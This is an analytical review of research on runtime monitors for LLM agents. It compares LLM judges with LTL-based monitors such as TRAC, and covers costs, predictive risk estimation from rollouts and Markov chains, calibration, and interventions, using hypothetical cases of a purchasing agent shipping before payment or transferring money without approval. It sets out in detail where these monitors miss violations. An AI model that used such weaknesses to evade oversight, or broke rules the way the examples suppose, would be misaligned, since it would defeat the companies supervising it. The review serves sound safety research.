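Trouble with temporal order probably doesn't fully explain why the largest judges did worse in the audit than small labellers with TRAC-R. On the artificial traces, frontier models handled the simple rule well even with 1,000 steps between the events. Most of the audit rules are about as simple, for example that the agent must not drop things or must examine an item right after taking it.

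One difference is that the judge gave one verdict per rule for an artificial trace, but in the audit it had to judge every action against every rule in a single answer. An agent that follows the rules in IPC-Trucks needs at least 60 actions besides driving to deliver all 20 packages, so with 27 rules the judge would have to make at least 1,620 judgements in one reply. The labeller had a much smaller task, because it only had to recognise facts about an action and never applied a rule. Some of TRAC-R's advantage may therefore come from splitting up the work, which one could also do for a judge by asking about one rule at a time. But TextWorld had only four rules and ScienceWorld five, so the number of rules can't explain the judges' errors there.

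The finding that true labels didn't help the judge is weaker evidence of poor temporal reasoning than the paper suggests. Read literally, the instructions allowed the judge to use the current action, past actions and the propositions true at the current step, but not those true at earlier steps. Under these instructions, a rule is broken if the current propositions and the action together contradict it. This works for a rule about the current state, such as whether a loading area is free, but less well for the ScienceWorld rule that the agent must measure a substance before boxing it. If "measure" is true only at the step of the measurement, a judge that follows the instructions has to find the measurement in the text of the past actions, which the labels were meant to make unnecessary.

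The ground truth also favours the monitor because it is TRAC-R's own output when given perfect labels. TRAC-R with an LLM labeller could therefore lose points only through wrong labels. A judge could also lose points by reading a rule differently from the formula, even when its reading was the natural one. Twelve of the 27 IPC-Trucks rules state that a certain package may be loaded at most once. If "load" is true only at the step of loading, TRAC-R reports the second loading and then resets, so it treats the third loading as the first. A judge that correctly flags the third loading is then marked wrong.

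Scoring by step adds a similar problem. If the agent takes an item and doesn't examine it next, the monitor reports the violation at the following step, while a judge might reasonably mark the step where the agent took the item. A judge that finds all four violations in a log but places one a step too early has three hits, one false alarm and one miss, which gives an F1 score of 0.75. The paper's definition of F1 also counts correctly identified "violations or satisfactions". TRAC-R returns "satisfied" at certain steps, but a judge could only label an action compliant or a violation, and the paper doesn't explain how these labels were matched.

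Some of these objections have good replies. The judges given examples saw how each rule applied, and the text of the knife rule specified at which step to report the violation. In IPC-Trucks, a program compiled the competition's own ordering rules into LTL, so the Toronto group had little room to choose a convenient reading, but the group translated the TextWorld and ScienceWorld rules by hand.

One could settle this by having people who know only the English rules mark the violations, then scoring both methods against their answers. Until then, the ranking in the audit is credible for these prompts and models, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The same caution applies to most of this field. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for seven of its nine principal claims as "very low" because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

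### Better prompts and newer models

The audited judges included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller models, all from 2024 and 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the tests with 2026 models. Other recent work gives only indirect evidence about how a better judge would do.

The prompt given to an LLM judge can make a large difference to how well it detects faults. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk in which a program inserts a fault into one step of a correct run, so each of the 400 runs has an exact label. The judge's score is the rate at which it flags faulty runs minus the rate at which it flags the correct runs they came from. A judge that can't tell them apart scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. On faults that left the final reply unchanged, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.69 when the prompt asked only about the reply and 1.00 when the prompt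 told it to check each step. The model saw every step of the run in both cases.

The same study shows why recall shouldn't be trusted alone. When the judge was given only the request and the final reply, it still flagged between 34% and 76% of four kinds of fault that do not change the reply. It could not have detected them, because its input was identical to that of the correct run. The figures were its false-alarm rate on correct runs. The F1 score in the Toronto audit penalises false alarms, so a judge could not get a good score there by flagging everything.

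*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) found an effect of similar size on agent traces in which people had marked the errors. A baseline judge located 138 of the 281 errors (49%), and a redesigned set of judges located 241 (86%). Neither study tested rules like R1 over long runs. The Toronto judges had already been told to examine every action, so they did not have the fault that Mohammadi corrected. But the results make it risky to generalize about LLM judges from one prompt.

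Using a newer model may not by itself improve results as much as expected. *AutoRAS* (2026) had models look for nine types of failure in 100 agent runs. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators in 94.9% of the judgements, GPT-5.4 in 96.4% and Gemini 3 Pro in 96.6%. This is weak evidence about temporal rules, since GPT-4o-mini left almost no room for improvement and a model can score high on such a test because most failures are absent from most runs.

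A closer parallel is *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), which tested models on tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, a ranking of formal languages by how complex a machine has to be to recognise them. Models became less reliable as the language grew more complex and as the input grew longer. Longer reasoning did not guarantee a correct answer. For example, qwen3-235b-a22b produced some of the longest chains of reasoning with only mediocre accuracy. LTL rules on finite traces belong to the lowest level, the regular languages, because a finite automaton can check them. They should therefore be among the easier tasks for a model, but it would still become less reliable as the log grew longer.

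Formal checking also seems to help even models built to reason at length. *VeryTrace* (2026) translates a model's reasoning into a formal language and then verifies it. On planning tasks it outperformed the other methods at every problem size, even when all of them used the same reasoning model, so the gain came from the formal stage. All the methods, including VeryTrace, did worse on larger problems. VeryTrace checks a model's own reasoning about a plan, which is a different task from auditing an agent's log against company rules.

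### Judges with tools

The LLM judges in the Toronto study by Alamdari and colleagues had to work everything out in text. A judge that can run code could check the simple rule with a few lines that store whether A has happened and then wait for B, however far apart the two are. Alamdari and colleagues suggest using LLMs to write monitors as code, but leave this for future work.

A judge that writes code to check a log has written its own monitor, so comparing it with TRAC means comparing two ways of producing a program. A company can check an LTL formula once and then use it for every log, while a judge that writes new code for each audit may interpret the rule differently each time. Its code can also contain the kinds of errors that models make when they translate rules into LTL. But code can count, compare amounts and match invoices with payments, all of which plain LTL does badly or not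 at all.

The available evidence on judges with tools mostly concerns the information they have access to. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) cites a comparison on coding tasks in which a judge with tools and access to the intermediate steps disagreed with the majority of human evaluators in 0.3% of decisions, while a plain LLM judge disagreed in 31%. According to the survey, the plain judge saw only final outputs, so its higher disagreement rate may have nothing to do with its lack of tools.

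*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that rule-based checkers and ordinary judges both struggle outside narrow domains, and studies judges that collect evidence by acting in the agent's environment. Acting in the environment could help a judge during or just after a run, but not an auditor who receives the log months later, when the environment has changed.

Ordinary code can also have access to information that an LLM judge lacks. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways to decide whether an agent had completed a task on a computer. An LLM judge read the action log, chose the steps likely to contain evidence and then examined their screenshots. A hand-written program inspected the application's state directly. The program agreed with human annotators on 113 of 120 tasks, while the judge agreed with them on 95. The judge often saw only part of a terminal window and had to infer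 the rest.

### What a judge can assess and a formula cannot

LLM judges do much better than fixed rules when a violation depends on what an action means rather than on its form. *AgentTrust* (2026) tested both on a collection of attacks that were mainly of this semantic kind. Fixed rules were right in 48.1% of cases and four LLM judges in 83.6% to 85.2%. Even the smallest judge caught the attacks that the rules missed, and the larger ones were more accurate only because they raised fewer false alarms.

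In *NEXUS* (2026), an LLM judge also beat a structured monitor that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. On the study's own benchmark of 200 cases, the judge, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 0.956 and the NEXUS monitor had 0.881. The result doesn't contradict the Toronto audit, because the NEXUS monitor differs from TRAC and the cases weren't chosen to test event order, but it shows that structured checks aren't always more accurate than an LLM judge.

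Some questions about a run can't be expressed as a formula. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026), the prompt requires the LLM judge to assess separately whether the agent faithfully served the user's request within its permitted scope, and whether it did something unsafe even if the user had asked for it. No list of propositions would cover all the ways an agent can fail to do what the user meant.

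Judges also assess quality, with moderate reliability. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on answer quality in 89% of cases, on faithfulness in 83% and on usefulness in 81%. Most of the 100 reference runs in the test were probably good on each measure, so agreement on bad runs could be lower.

TRAC can use some of this ability through its labeller whenever the question concerns one event, as with the rule about a warm greeting. Whether the agent served the user's intent depends on the whole run, and turning that question into a proposition would only move the entire judgement into the labeller.

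Rules about rates don't fit LTL either, but checking them doesn't require an LLM judge. For a limit on the false-alarm rate over a rolling window, *SoK* suggests, among other options, a stream language that computes with numbers, which will count more reliably than a language model.

*BabelJudge* (2026) lists three weaknesses of LLM judges on agent logs: they prefer longer runs, overlook calls to tools that don't exist, and overlook wrong arguments. The last would be serious for R3, "No large transfer before a human approves", because the amount is an argument of the call. Code that compares the amount with the limit does not have this problem.

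It seems sensible to use formulas to check the order of an agent's steps and an LLM judge to check meaning. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) proposes a similar split for testing agents before release. Deterministic checks of the agent's steps and policies would stay in place, and an optional LLM judge would look for paraphrased fabrications, summaries the evidence doesn't support, and disclosures that are harmful only in context. The judge's verdicts would be advisory at first, and the team would compare them with independent human labels before letting them block a release. Nobody has evaluated this proposal yet.

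### The cost of labelling each step and of judging once

Alamdari and colleagues argue that their method makes audits affordable because a small labeller can replace an expensive judge. They give no costs, and it isn't obvious that the labeller is cheaper, since it may need a call for every step while the judge reads the log once.

Take a run of 50 steps with 100 tokens each. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which providers charge for models.) Assume that the labeller needs 500 tokens of instructions and propositions, and the judge 1,000 tokens of instructions and rules. Ignoring the models' answers, the amounts of text are:

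| Method | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, once at the end | 1 | 6,000 |
| Labeller, current step only | 50 | 30,000 |
| Labeller, whole history at each step | 50 | 152,500 |
| Judge, after every step | 50 | 177,500 |

The first figure is realistic because *MCAIR* (2026) measured an average of about 5,000 to 5,500 tokens for a judge that reads a complete agent run.

When auditing finished runs, labelling each step takes five times as many tokens as judging once, but whether it costs more depends on the models. In *AutoRAS*, checking the same 100 runs cost $4.89 with GPT-5.4 and $0.31 with GPT-4o-mini, a ratio of about 16. At that ratio, a small labeller costs about a third as much as a large judge if it reads only the current step, and about 1.6 times as much if it has to read the whole history at every step. The claim that TRAC is cheaper holds for propositions that can be labelled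 from a single step, but may not hold for others.

A judge that reads the log only at the end of a run can't warn anybody in time. One that reads the growing log after every step needs about six times as many tokens as a labeller that reads only the current step. Providers often charge less for text that a model has already read, which would narrow the difference in cost.

An LLM judge is cheap enough for many uses. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies AI safety, recommends several models for grading the severity of what happens in a transcript. They cost from $0.04 per transcript for Gemini 3 Flash to $0.42 for Claude Opus 4.8, so judging 10,000 runs a month would cost between $400 and $4,200. Apollo Research also found that no single model fully matched its own assessments, and suggests combining several models where accuracy matters, which raises the price.

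Delay may matter more than money. *MCAIR* reports about one to three seconds for each call to a judge. In the *NEXUS* test, GPT-4o took about 1.2 seconds per decision, while the structured monitor took 0.0002 seconds. *Soteria* (2026), a system that enforces formal rules on agents, checks each specification directly on the recorded trace, with negligible overhead compared with running the language model. A monitor that uses an LLM labeller loses this speed, because each labelling call takes about as long as a call to a judge.

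Using code to assign labels avoids most of this token use. If the purchasing company uses an LLM only to label "approve", and a manager writes something at five of the 50 steps, the LLM reads 3,000 tokens, or 5,000 if each call also includes the four previous steps. Either way, it reads less than the 6,000 tokens needed for a single judgement at the end, and the monitor gives its verdicts while the agent is still running.

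## How can a monitor estimate the risk of a violation before it happens?

TRAC reports a violation of R1 at the step where the purchasing agent books an unpaid shipment. Someone then has to cancel the booking. A predictive monitor estimates how likely the agent is to break the rule within the next k steps.

Alamdari and colleagues define this probability in terms of verdicts. Write vₜ for the verdict at step t, and let the monitoring pattern π be the set of verdict sequences that the company wants warnings about. After t steps with history h, the predictive monitor computes

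f̂(h) = Pr[(vₜ, vₜ₊₁, …, vₜ₊ₖ) ∈ π]

If π contains every sequence with at least one "violated", f̂(h) is the risk of a violation within k steps. A pattern can also describe a good outcome, such as reaching "satisfied", and then a low probability is the warning. Because the sequence starts with the current verdict vₜ, the violation pattern gives a probability of 1 whenever the agent has just broken the rule. A company that only wants warnings about new violations needs a pattern that ignores vₜ.

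An LTL₃ verdict depends on which continuations of a run are logically possible. To estimate the probability of a violation, a monitor must also predict which of these the agent is likely to produce, using a source such as the agent's own model, another LLM or statistics from past runs.

### Rules that need no forecast

A monitor can prevent violations of R1 without prediction if it sees each tool call before the call runs. ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, blocks any proposed call that would permanently violate a rule, so the unpaid booking never goes through. The same check would work for all the rules that Alamdari and colleagues used to test prediction in IPC-Trucks and ScienceWorld. For example, one rule requires the agent to look around in the step after it enters a room, so a monitor can detect the violation as soon as the agent proposes any other action at that step.

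Prediction helps when a violation becomes hard to avoid before it occurs. Suppose an invoice must be paid within five steps, and a payment takes three: fetching the bank details, creating the payment and confirming it. If the agent starts on something else with three steps left, it will miss the deadline. But none of its calls breaks the rule until the last step, when blocking the call no longer helps. Prediction also helps when the monitor can't hold back the agent's output, such as when a customer reads the text as the agent writes it.

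### Sampling possible continuations

The Toronto study estimates the risk by sampling. The monitor gives the agent's model the real history and lets it continue for k steps. The result is a rollout, one possible continuation of the run. Its actions are only text, and nothing executes them. The labeller then labels each step, and progression shows whether the rule ends up violated. The monitor draws m rollouts in this way and takes the share that match the pattern:

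f̂(h) ≈ (number of rollouts whose verdicts are in π) / m

Here are five invented three-step rollouts for the purchasing agent, each continuing from a first step in which an invoice arrived. The last two columns are for R1 and for R2′, which requires payment within two steps of the invoice.

| Rollout | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | R1 | R2′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pay | ship | (none) | satisfied | undecided so far |
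| 2 | (none) | pay | ship | satisfied | undecided so far |
| 3 | ship | pay | (none) | violated | undecided so far |
| 4 | (none) | (none) | (none) | undecided so far | violated |
| 5 | pay | (none) | ship | satisfied | undecided so far |

One rollout in five violates R1, so the estimated risk for R1 is 20%. A different rollout violates R2′, so the estimated risk for R2′ is also 20%. The monitor checks every rule against the same rollouts, so adding a rule requires no further calls to the agent's model.

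The reset in TRAC-R can distort the estimate. If the "pay" label were true only at the step when payment happens, TRAC-R would also flag the compliant shipments in rollouts 1, 2 and 5, and the estimated risk for R1 would rise from 20% to 80%.

Rollout 4 counts as harmless for R1, although the agent might ship without payment at step 5. The horizon k determines how much of the future the estimate covers. Alamdari and colleagues set it to three steps, which is too short for some rules. In TextWorld, for example, the agent may take the knife only if it uses it within four steps. If the agent takes the knife at step 10 and doesn't use it, the violation falls at step 14, so a three-step forecast can first detect it at step 11. To warn at step 9, before the agent takes the knife, the monitor would need a five-step horizon. A longer horizon requires more calls, and the model bases each extra step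 on the steps it has already predicted.

### How many rollouts are enough?

With few rollouts, the estimate depends heavily on chance. If the true risk is 20%, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five rollouts contain no violations and the monitor estimates the risk as zero.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of rollouts needed for a chosen accuracy. If p is the true risk, then for any margin ε

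Pr(|f̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

For an estimate within 0.1 of the true risk with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. This requires m ≥ ln(40)/0.02 ≈ 184.4, so the monitor needs 185 rollouts. At k = 3, they take 555 calls to the agent's model at every step of the run. The table compares other numbers of rollouts.

| Rollouts | Calls per step at k = 3 | Margin at 95% confidence | Chance of missing a 20% risk entirely | Chance of missing a 1% risk entirely |
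|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.61 | 33% | 95% |
| 20 | 60 | 0.30 | 1% | 82% |
| 185 | 555 | 0.10 | almost 0 | 16% |
| 738 | 2,214 | 0.05 | almost 0 | 0.06% |

In a run of 50 steps, 185 rollouts per step require 27,750 calls, while the agent itself makes 50. If an LLM assigns the labels, each step of each rollout also needs a labelling call, which doubles the total.

These figures are cautious because Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true risk is. If the risk is near 20%, the usual normal approximation gives the same margin with about 62 rollouts. A company may only need to know whether the risk is above a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a monitor using five rollouts raises a false alarm in about 6% of situations where the true risk is 20% and detects 94% of those where it is 80%. A handful of rollouts can therefore separate fairly safe situations from very dangerous ones,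 but not a risk of 40% from one of 60%.

The risk of a rare violation is the hardest to estimate. A margin of error of 10 percentage points is useless when the risk is 1%, because a monitor that always estimates zero would meet it. A monitor needs 299 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one violation at that risk. For a standard error of one fifth of the risk, it needs 100 rollouts when the risk is 20% and 2,475 when the risk is 1%. Five rollouts without a violation are weak evidence that the risk is low, because they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true risk of up to 45%.

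Labelling errors make this worse. Suppose that at 2% of steps, the labeller reports a shipment that didn't happen. While R1 is still undecided, about 6% of three-step rollouts will then show a false violation, even if the agent would never ship without payment. Running more rollouts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error, which is large enough to hide a real risk of 1%.

The Toronto paper does not report how many rollouts it used for prediction, so we cannot tell how precise its risk estimates were. The five samples it mentions are alternative outputs that one of the interventions generates. The paper also does not report the threshold at which the monitor intervened.

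### Rollouts without replies

Nothing executes the actions in a rollout, so no tool or person replies to them. The algorithm by Alamdari and colleagues substitutes empty inputs for the missing replies, and the agent's model continues generating. This is correct for a chatbot's answer of several sentences, where the later inputs really are empty. But if the agent uses tools, the rollout leaves out the tool results that would follow its actions in a real run.

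R3, "No large transfer before a human approves", shows the effect of empty inputs. Approval comes from a manager's message, so a rollout with empty inputs can't contain a real approval. If the agent asks for approval and gets no answer, it may keep waiting, or it may assume consent and make the transfer. The rollouts therefore measure how the agent behaves when it gets no replies. This can overestimate the risk, because in practice the manager would have answered. It can also underestimate the risk, because some violations start with a reply. For example, the agent may ship an order after the payment service declines the payment, but the service never declines a payment in a rollout with empty inputs.

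The paper describes two versions of the estimator. One uses the real next input and leaves only the later inputs empty, while the full algorithm leaves them all empty. The first is better whenever the next input has already arrived, and with a horizon of one step it leaves no inputs empty.

The study's environments, IPC-Trucks, TextWorld and ScienceWorld, are programs, so one could get their replies by copying the current state of the game and running each rollout on the copy. A company could do something similar with a test version of its payment service, but it would still need another source for the manager's messages.

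Several systems from 2026 estimate this risk with a world model, a model that predicts how the environment responds to an action. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes two of them, SafePred and SafeMCP, in which an LLM reasons about the likely consequences of an action before the agent takes it. It also notes that such look-ahead can take a lot of computation for each action, and proposes a more efficient guardrail based on a risk-aware world model. Using an LLM to simulate every reply in the 185 rollouts above would raise the number of calls per step from 555 to 1,110, or to 1,665 with an LLM labeller.

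Simulated replies can be wrong, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of the risks of world models, points out that errors can accumulate over an imagined sequence of events. If a simulator gets each reply right with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent, every reply is right in 73% of three-reply rollouts and 35% of ten-reply rollouts. The review also notes that a system that optimises against a world model can come to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A monitor that compares several possible actions and keeps the one with the lowest predicted risk may therefore choose an action only because the simulator underestimated its risk.

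According to *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), earlier work found that the usefulness of text-based world models depends on how much of the agent's behaviour they cover and how complex the environment is. Such a simulator will probably predict a declined payment well if it has data from thousands of exchanges with the payment service. It will have much less data on unusual requests from new suppliers, where a warning would matter most.

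### Rollouts at a different temperature

The rollouts also came from a different probability distribution than the agent's actions. Temperature controls how random a language model's choices are, and Alamdari and colleagues ran the agents at 0.2 but drew the rollouts at 0.8.

To see how much this matters, take a decision that depends on a single word. If one word is r times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. Suppose that at temperature 1 the agent's model is four times as likely to write "pay" as "ship", and that it considers no other word. The results at the two temperatures used in the study are:

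| Temperature | "Pay" compared with "ship" | Probability of "ship" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (rollouts) | 5.7 times as likely | 15% |
| 0.2 (agent) | 1,024 times as likely | 0.1% |

The monitor would estimate a risk of about 15% for an agent that almost never ships first. If "ship" were the more likely word by the same factor, the monitor would underestimate the risk, giving 85% for an agent that ships first 99.9% of the time. Real actions consist of many words, and other actions can lead to the same violation, so the size of the error will vary, but drawing more rollouts can't remove it.

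The higher temperature has a reasonable motive, since at 0.2 most rollouts would be nearly identical and a small sample would seldom contain an unlikely violation. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method for studying rare events, draws from a distribution in which the event is more common, then weights each draw to correct for the difference. In the first example, a rollout that ships first would have a weight of about 0.0065 instead of 1. The Toronto estimator gives every rollout the same weight. Correcting it would require the probability of each word at both temperatures, which not every provider of a black-box model reveals.

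Without the correction, the result is better understood as a risk score than as a probability. A higher score may still mean more danger, and a company could find a useful threshold by trial. But a threshold of 0.3 wouldn't mean that the monitor acts when the chance of a violation reaches 30%.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if, for example, a violation follows within k steps in about 20% of the cases where it estimates a 20% risk. The Toronto paper reports no measure of calibration. Its experiments included runs without intervention, so the group could have run the predictor on those and compared its estimates with the outcomes. Runs with intervention are unsuitable for this test because if the monitor intervenes at an estimate of 60% and no violation follows, nobody knows whether the estimate was too high or the intervention worked.

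Small samples worsen calibration even when the rollouts come from the right distribution. With five rollouts, the estimate can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. Many steps with an estimate of 0% have a true risk of 10% or 20%, so violations will follow some of them. Laplace smoothing corrects for this by adding one imaginary rollout with a violation and one without, so zero violations in five rollouts give an estimate of 1/7, or 14%. This is too high for an agent that hardly ever breaks the rule, but it avoids reporting certainty from five samples.

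### Asking a language model for the risk

Alamdari and colleagues also propose asking an LLM directly how likely a violation is. They cite evidence that language models can partly judge their own outputs, but they did not test the idea. This method would need one LLM call per step instead of hundreds. The prompt could include the residual formula in plain English, so the model would not have to work out from the log whether the agent has already paid.

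The model's answer has no error bound. A second call may return a different number, and averaging many answers removes this variation but not a bias they share. A company would need to test the method's calibration before setting a threshold for it. This would take little effort because it only requires logs of finished runs. The company would give the model the beginning of each log, then use the rest to check whether a violation followed.

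### Learning the risk from past runs

ProbGuard, first circulated as *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025), does most of its work before the agent starts, by learning a Markov chain from recorded runs. A Markov chain is a model with a fixed set of states in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Here, each state records which of the rule's propositions are true and which are false. In one example, a household robot must not switch on a microwave with a fork inside. At the start of the task, the chain gave a 4% probability that this would eventually happen. Once the fork was in the microwave, the probability rose to 34%, although the robot had not yet done anything forbidden.

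For R1, three states are enough, one for each verdict. Suppose a company has recorded 30 runs. Over all of them, the agent took 100 steps while R1 was undecided. After 70 of these steps the rule was still undecided, at 27 the agent paid, and at 3 it shipped without paying. The chain then gives a 3% risk of a violation at the next step. The risk within three steps is

0.03 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7²) ≈ 6.6%

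and the risk that the agent will ever ship without paying is 3/30, or 10%.

If the agent had paid first in all 30 runs, this calculation would give a risk of zero. ProbGuard's learning algorithm avoids this with Laplace's correction, which adds one imaginary observation for each transition that could occur. With 70 undecided steps, 30 payments and no unpaid shipments, the risk of eventually violating R1 becomes 1/32, or about 3%, all of which comes from the correction.

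The chain avoids two problems of the Toronto rollouts. Its transitions come from complete runs, which include the environment's replies and use the agent's real temperature, and it is much faster. For their household agent, Wang and Sun calculate the probability for every state in advance and look it up during the run, which takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for small chains and less than 50 for a chain with 32 states.

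The main weakness of ProbGuard's chain is that it estimates risk from the current state alone. If the agent writes "I'll ship now and pay later", the labels do not change, so the estimated risk stays the same. A rollout starts from the full history and would probably reflect the announcement. Wang and Sun acknowledge that leaving out relevant history can bias the estimates. In their experiments, ProbGuard did not update the chain during use. If the provider replaces the agent's model, the company has to record new runs.

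### How far ProbGuard's guarantee reaches

ProbGuard has a statistical guarantee similar to the one for rollouts. Wang and Sun calculate that between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs are enough to bring the estimated probability of a violation within 0.1 of the true one at 95% confidence. The lower figure matches the number of rollouts given by Hoeffding's inequality, but the company needs these runs only once. At 50 steps each, 185 runs take 9,250 model calls. Sampling 185 rollouts at every step of a single monitored run takes three times as many.

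These figures apply to a chain built from plain frequencies. Laplace's correction allows a stronger form of the guarantee that covers a wider range of properties. This form requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. It cannot be achieved for self-driving cars, because the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time and the transitions that matter rarely appear in the runs.

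The experiments used only 30 runs per scenario. Wang and Sun say that this is too few for the guarantee, but that they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful anyway. For a single probability estimated directly from 30 independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 0.25. The guarantee also assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states, and more runs would not correct a poor choice of states.

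The most detailed results on prediction come from Apollo, a driving system controlled by neural networks and hand-written rules rather than by an LLM. ProbGuard raised an alarm before the violation in all seven test scenarios. It raises an alarm when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, so a higher threshold means an earlier alarm. The table gives the warning times in the two collision scenarios and the false alarm rate on runs in which nothing went wrong.

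| Alarm if the probability of staying safe is below | Warning, first collision | Warning, second collision | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.34 s | 12.57 s | 0% |
| 50% | 1.76 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 70% | 23.87 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, which is one of the study's main results, came at a threshold where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so the alarm could not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. At the only threshold without false alarms, the warning came a third of a second before the collision in the first scenario and a hundredth of a second before the violation in a scenario about stopping at a red light.

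Wang and Sun call the probabilities "well-calibrated", but they report no measure of calibration. In their example, the estimated collision risk of a left turn rises from 47% to 57% when another road user has priority. The increase makes sense, but it doesn't show that either figure is right. If the estimates were calibrated, at least half of the runs that reached a risk of 50% would end in a violation. The false-alarm test contained only safe runs, so it can't show whether the estimates are calibrated. For the household agent, which does run on an LLM, they report the results of intervening but not the accuracy of the forecasts.

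*SafetyDrift* (2026) applies a similar method to LLM agents. It uses an absorbing Markov chain, in which the agent can enter some states but never leave them, as with "violated" in basic TRAC. The monitor also accounts for the category of the task. It detected 94.7% of violations, with 3.7 steps of warning, and needed negligible computation. The driving results show why readers need to consider this detection rate together with the rate of false alarms.

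The study also found that tasks involving communication or data handling lead to violations more often than technical tasks. Some kinds of task have a point of no return, after which a violation is very likely, while others have none. Preliminary tests with different models suggest that these patterns depend more on the task than on the model. If further tests confirm this, a company could keep part of what it learned from past runs when it changes models. It would also need separate chains for purchasing and customer service, because one chain for both would average their risks.

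### Extending a curve

A monitor for a machine can often predict violations without data from past runs. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses only the recent states of a system whose equations and controller are unknown. The method estimates how fast the state is changing, and how that rate is changing, from the differences between successive observations. It then predicts future states with a Taylor expansion, which uses a curve's rates of change at one point to approximate the curve nearby. In the simplest case, if a robot was 10, 8 and 6 metres from a wall at the last three observations, the method predicts distances of 4, 2 and 0 metres, and so a collision in three steps.

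The method's prediction error has an upper limit if the system and its controller are smooth, meaning roughly that they have no sudden jumps. In experiments by Henzinger and colleagues, the method needed little computing power and was significantly more accurate than earlier predictive safety monitoring methods.

An LLM agent does not meet the smoothness condition. "Paid" is either true or false, and the steps before a payment contain no gradual change to extrapolate. The method might still suit quantities that build up over a run, such as an agent's total spending under a daily limit. But a single large transfer would break the limit without any trend leading up to it.

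### Learning from business logs

Companies that monitor their own procedures have more suitable data. Alamdari and colleagues point to predictive business-process monitoring, which forecasts the next activities in a case, how long they will take, or whether the case will break a rule. They cite *Predictive Business Process Monitoring with LSTM Neural Networks*, by Tax, Verenich and colleagues (2017). An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time and retains information about earlier elements. After training on logs of finished cases, it can predict the rest of a new case one event at a time.

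For R1, one could train the network on sequences of labels such as "invoice, pay, ship", sample many continuations and count how many violate the rule. The forecast can depend on the whole sequence so far, as in a rollout, and includes the effect of the environment's replies, as in ProbGuard's chain. The network is so small that generating hundreds of continuations takes less computation than a single call to an LLM. However, the forecast can't use anything in the text that the labels leave out. Training also requires many logs from the agent itself, because records of human purchasers would show how often people ship before paying, rather than how often the agent does.

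A network of this kind has no built-in error bound, but a company can add one with conformal prediction. Wang and Sun mention earlier work that combined this technique with runtime verification. The company sets aside some finished runs that were not used in training and measures how far the forecasts were from the actual values in each. With 99 such runs, it takes the 95th smallest error as its margin. In a new run, there is then at least a 95% probability that the actual value will lie within that margin of the forecast, regardless of the network's internal structure.

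The technique works for quantities such as the number of steps until payment, which a company could compare with a deadline. Its guarantee is an average over all runs, so the forecasts can be much worse for an unusual supplier. The guarantee also requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the 99 old ones. Those conditions change when the provider updates the model, and they can change as soon as the monitor acts on its forecasts, because the agent then no longer behaves as it did in the recorded runs.

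## Does acting on the monitor's warnings reduce violations?

TRAC-P+I extends TRAC-R with a predictor and interventions. The predictor uses sampling to estimate the risk of a violation within the next k steps. When this estimate, f̂, is at least τ, a threshold that the company chooses, the monitor intervenes by changing the agent's input or output. The algorithm by Alamdari and colleagues works this way, but the main text of their paper mostly uses the opposite convention, in which f̂ is the probability of a good outcome and a low value triggers the intervention.

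### The three interventions

Suppose the purchasing agent has not paid yet, and the predictor estimates a 60% risk that it will break R1, "No shipment before payment". TRAC-P+I can respond in one of three ways:

- Resampling: the monitor draws five candidate outputs from the agent's own model and keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- Adding to the prompt: the monitor puts the residual formula into plain words, adds it to the agent's prompt and tells the agent to double-check that its answer complies.
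- Switching: the monitor replaces the agent's output with one from a copy of the same model. The copy's prompt contains the rules and the past actions but not the task.

Resampling works only if the candidates differ. Alamdari and colleagues sampled them at temperature 0.8, the same as the rollouts, rather than at the agent's usual 0.2. In the earlier example, where the model strongly prefers "ship" to "pay", the chance that at least one of five candidates pays first is about 0.5% at temperature 0.2 and 56% at 0.8. If all five candidates break a rule, the monitor still passes one of them on.

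The residual formula adds the most information to the prompt when a duty is pending. Right after an invoice, the residual of R2′, which sets a two-step limit on payment, requires the agent to pay now or at the next step. For R1, the residual formula is R1 itself until the agent pays, so the added text repeats a rule already in the prompt.

The published algorithm estimates the risk before it examines the agent's next output. If the estimate is too high, it replaces that output without checking whether the output would have broken a rule, so it may discard a payment because most rollouts contained a shipment. It doesn't check the replacement either, although the paper's definition of an intervening monitor requires that interventions never raise the risk. Resampling comes closest to meeting this definition because it compares several candidates.

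### The experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested each method in 40 runs on simplified tasks in their three environments. In IPC-Trucks, the agent had to deliver five packages under 15 rules. In TextWorld, it had to find and cut four or five ingredients, prepare a meal and eat it. In ScienceWorld, it had to mix green paint under eight rules, including one against picking up or pouring yellow paint. The agents received the rules again at every step, with or without an intervention. The predictor looked three steps ahead, and TRAC-R with perfect labels counted the violations.

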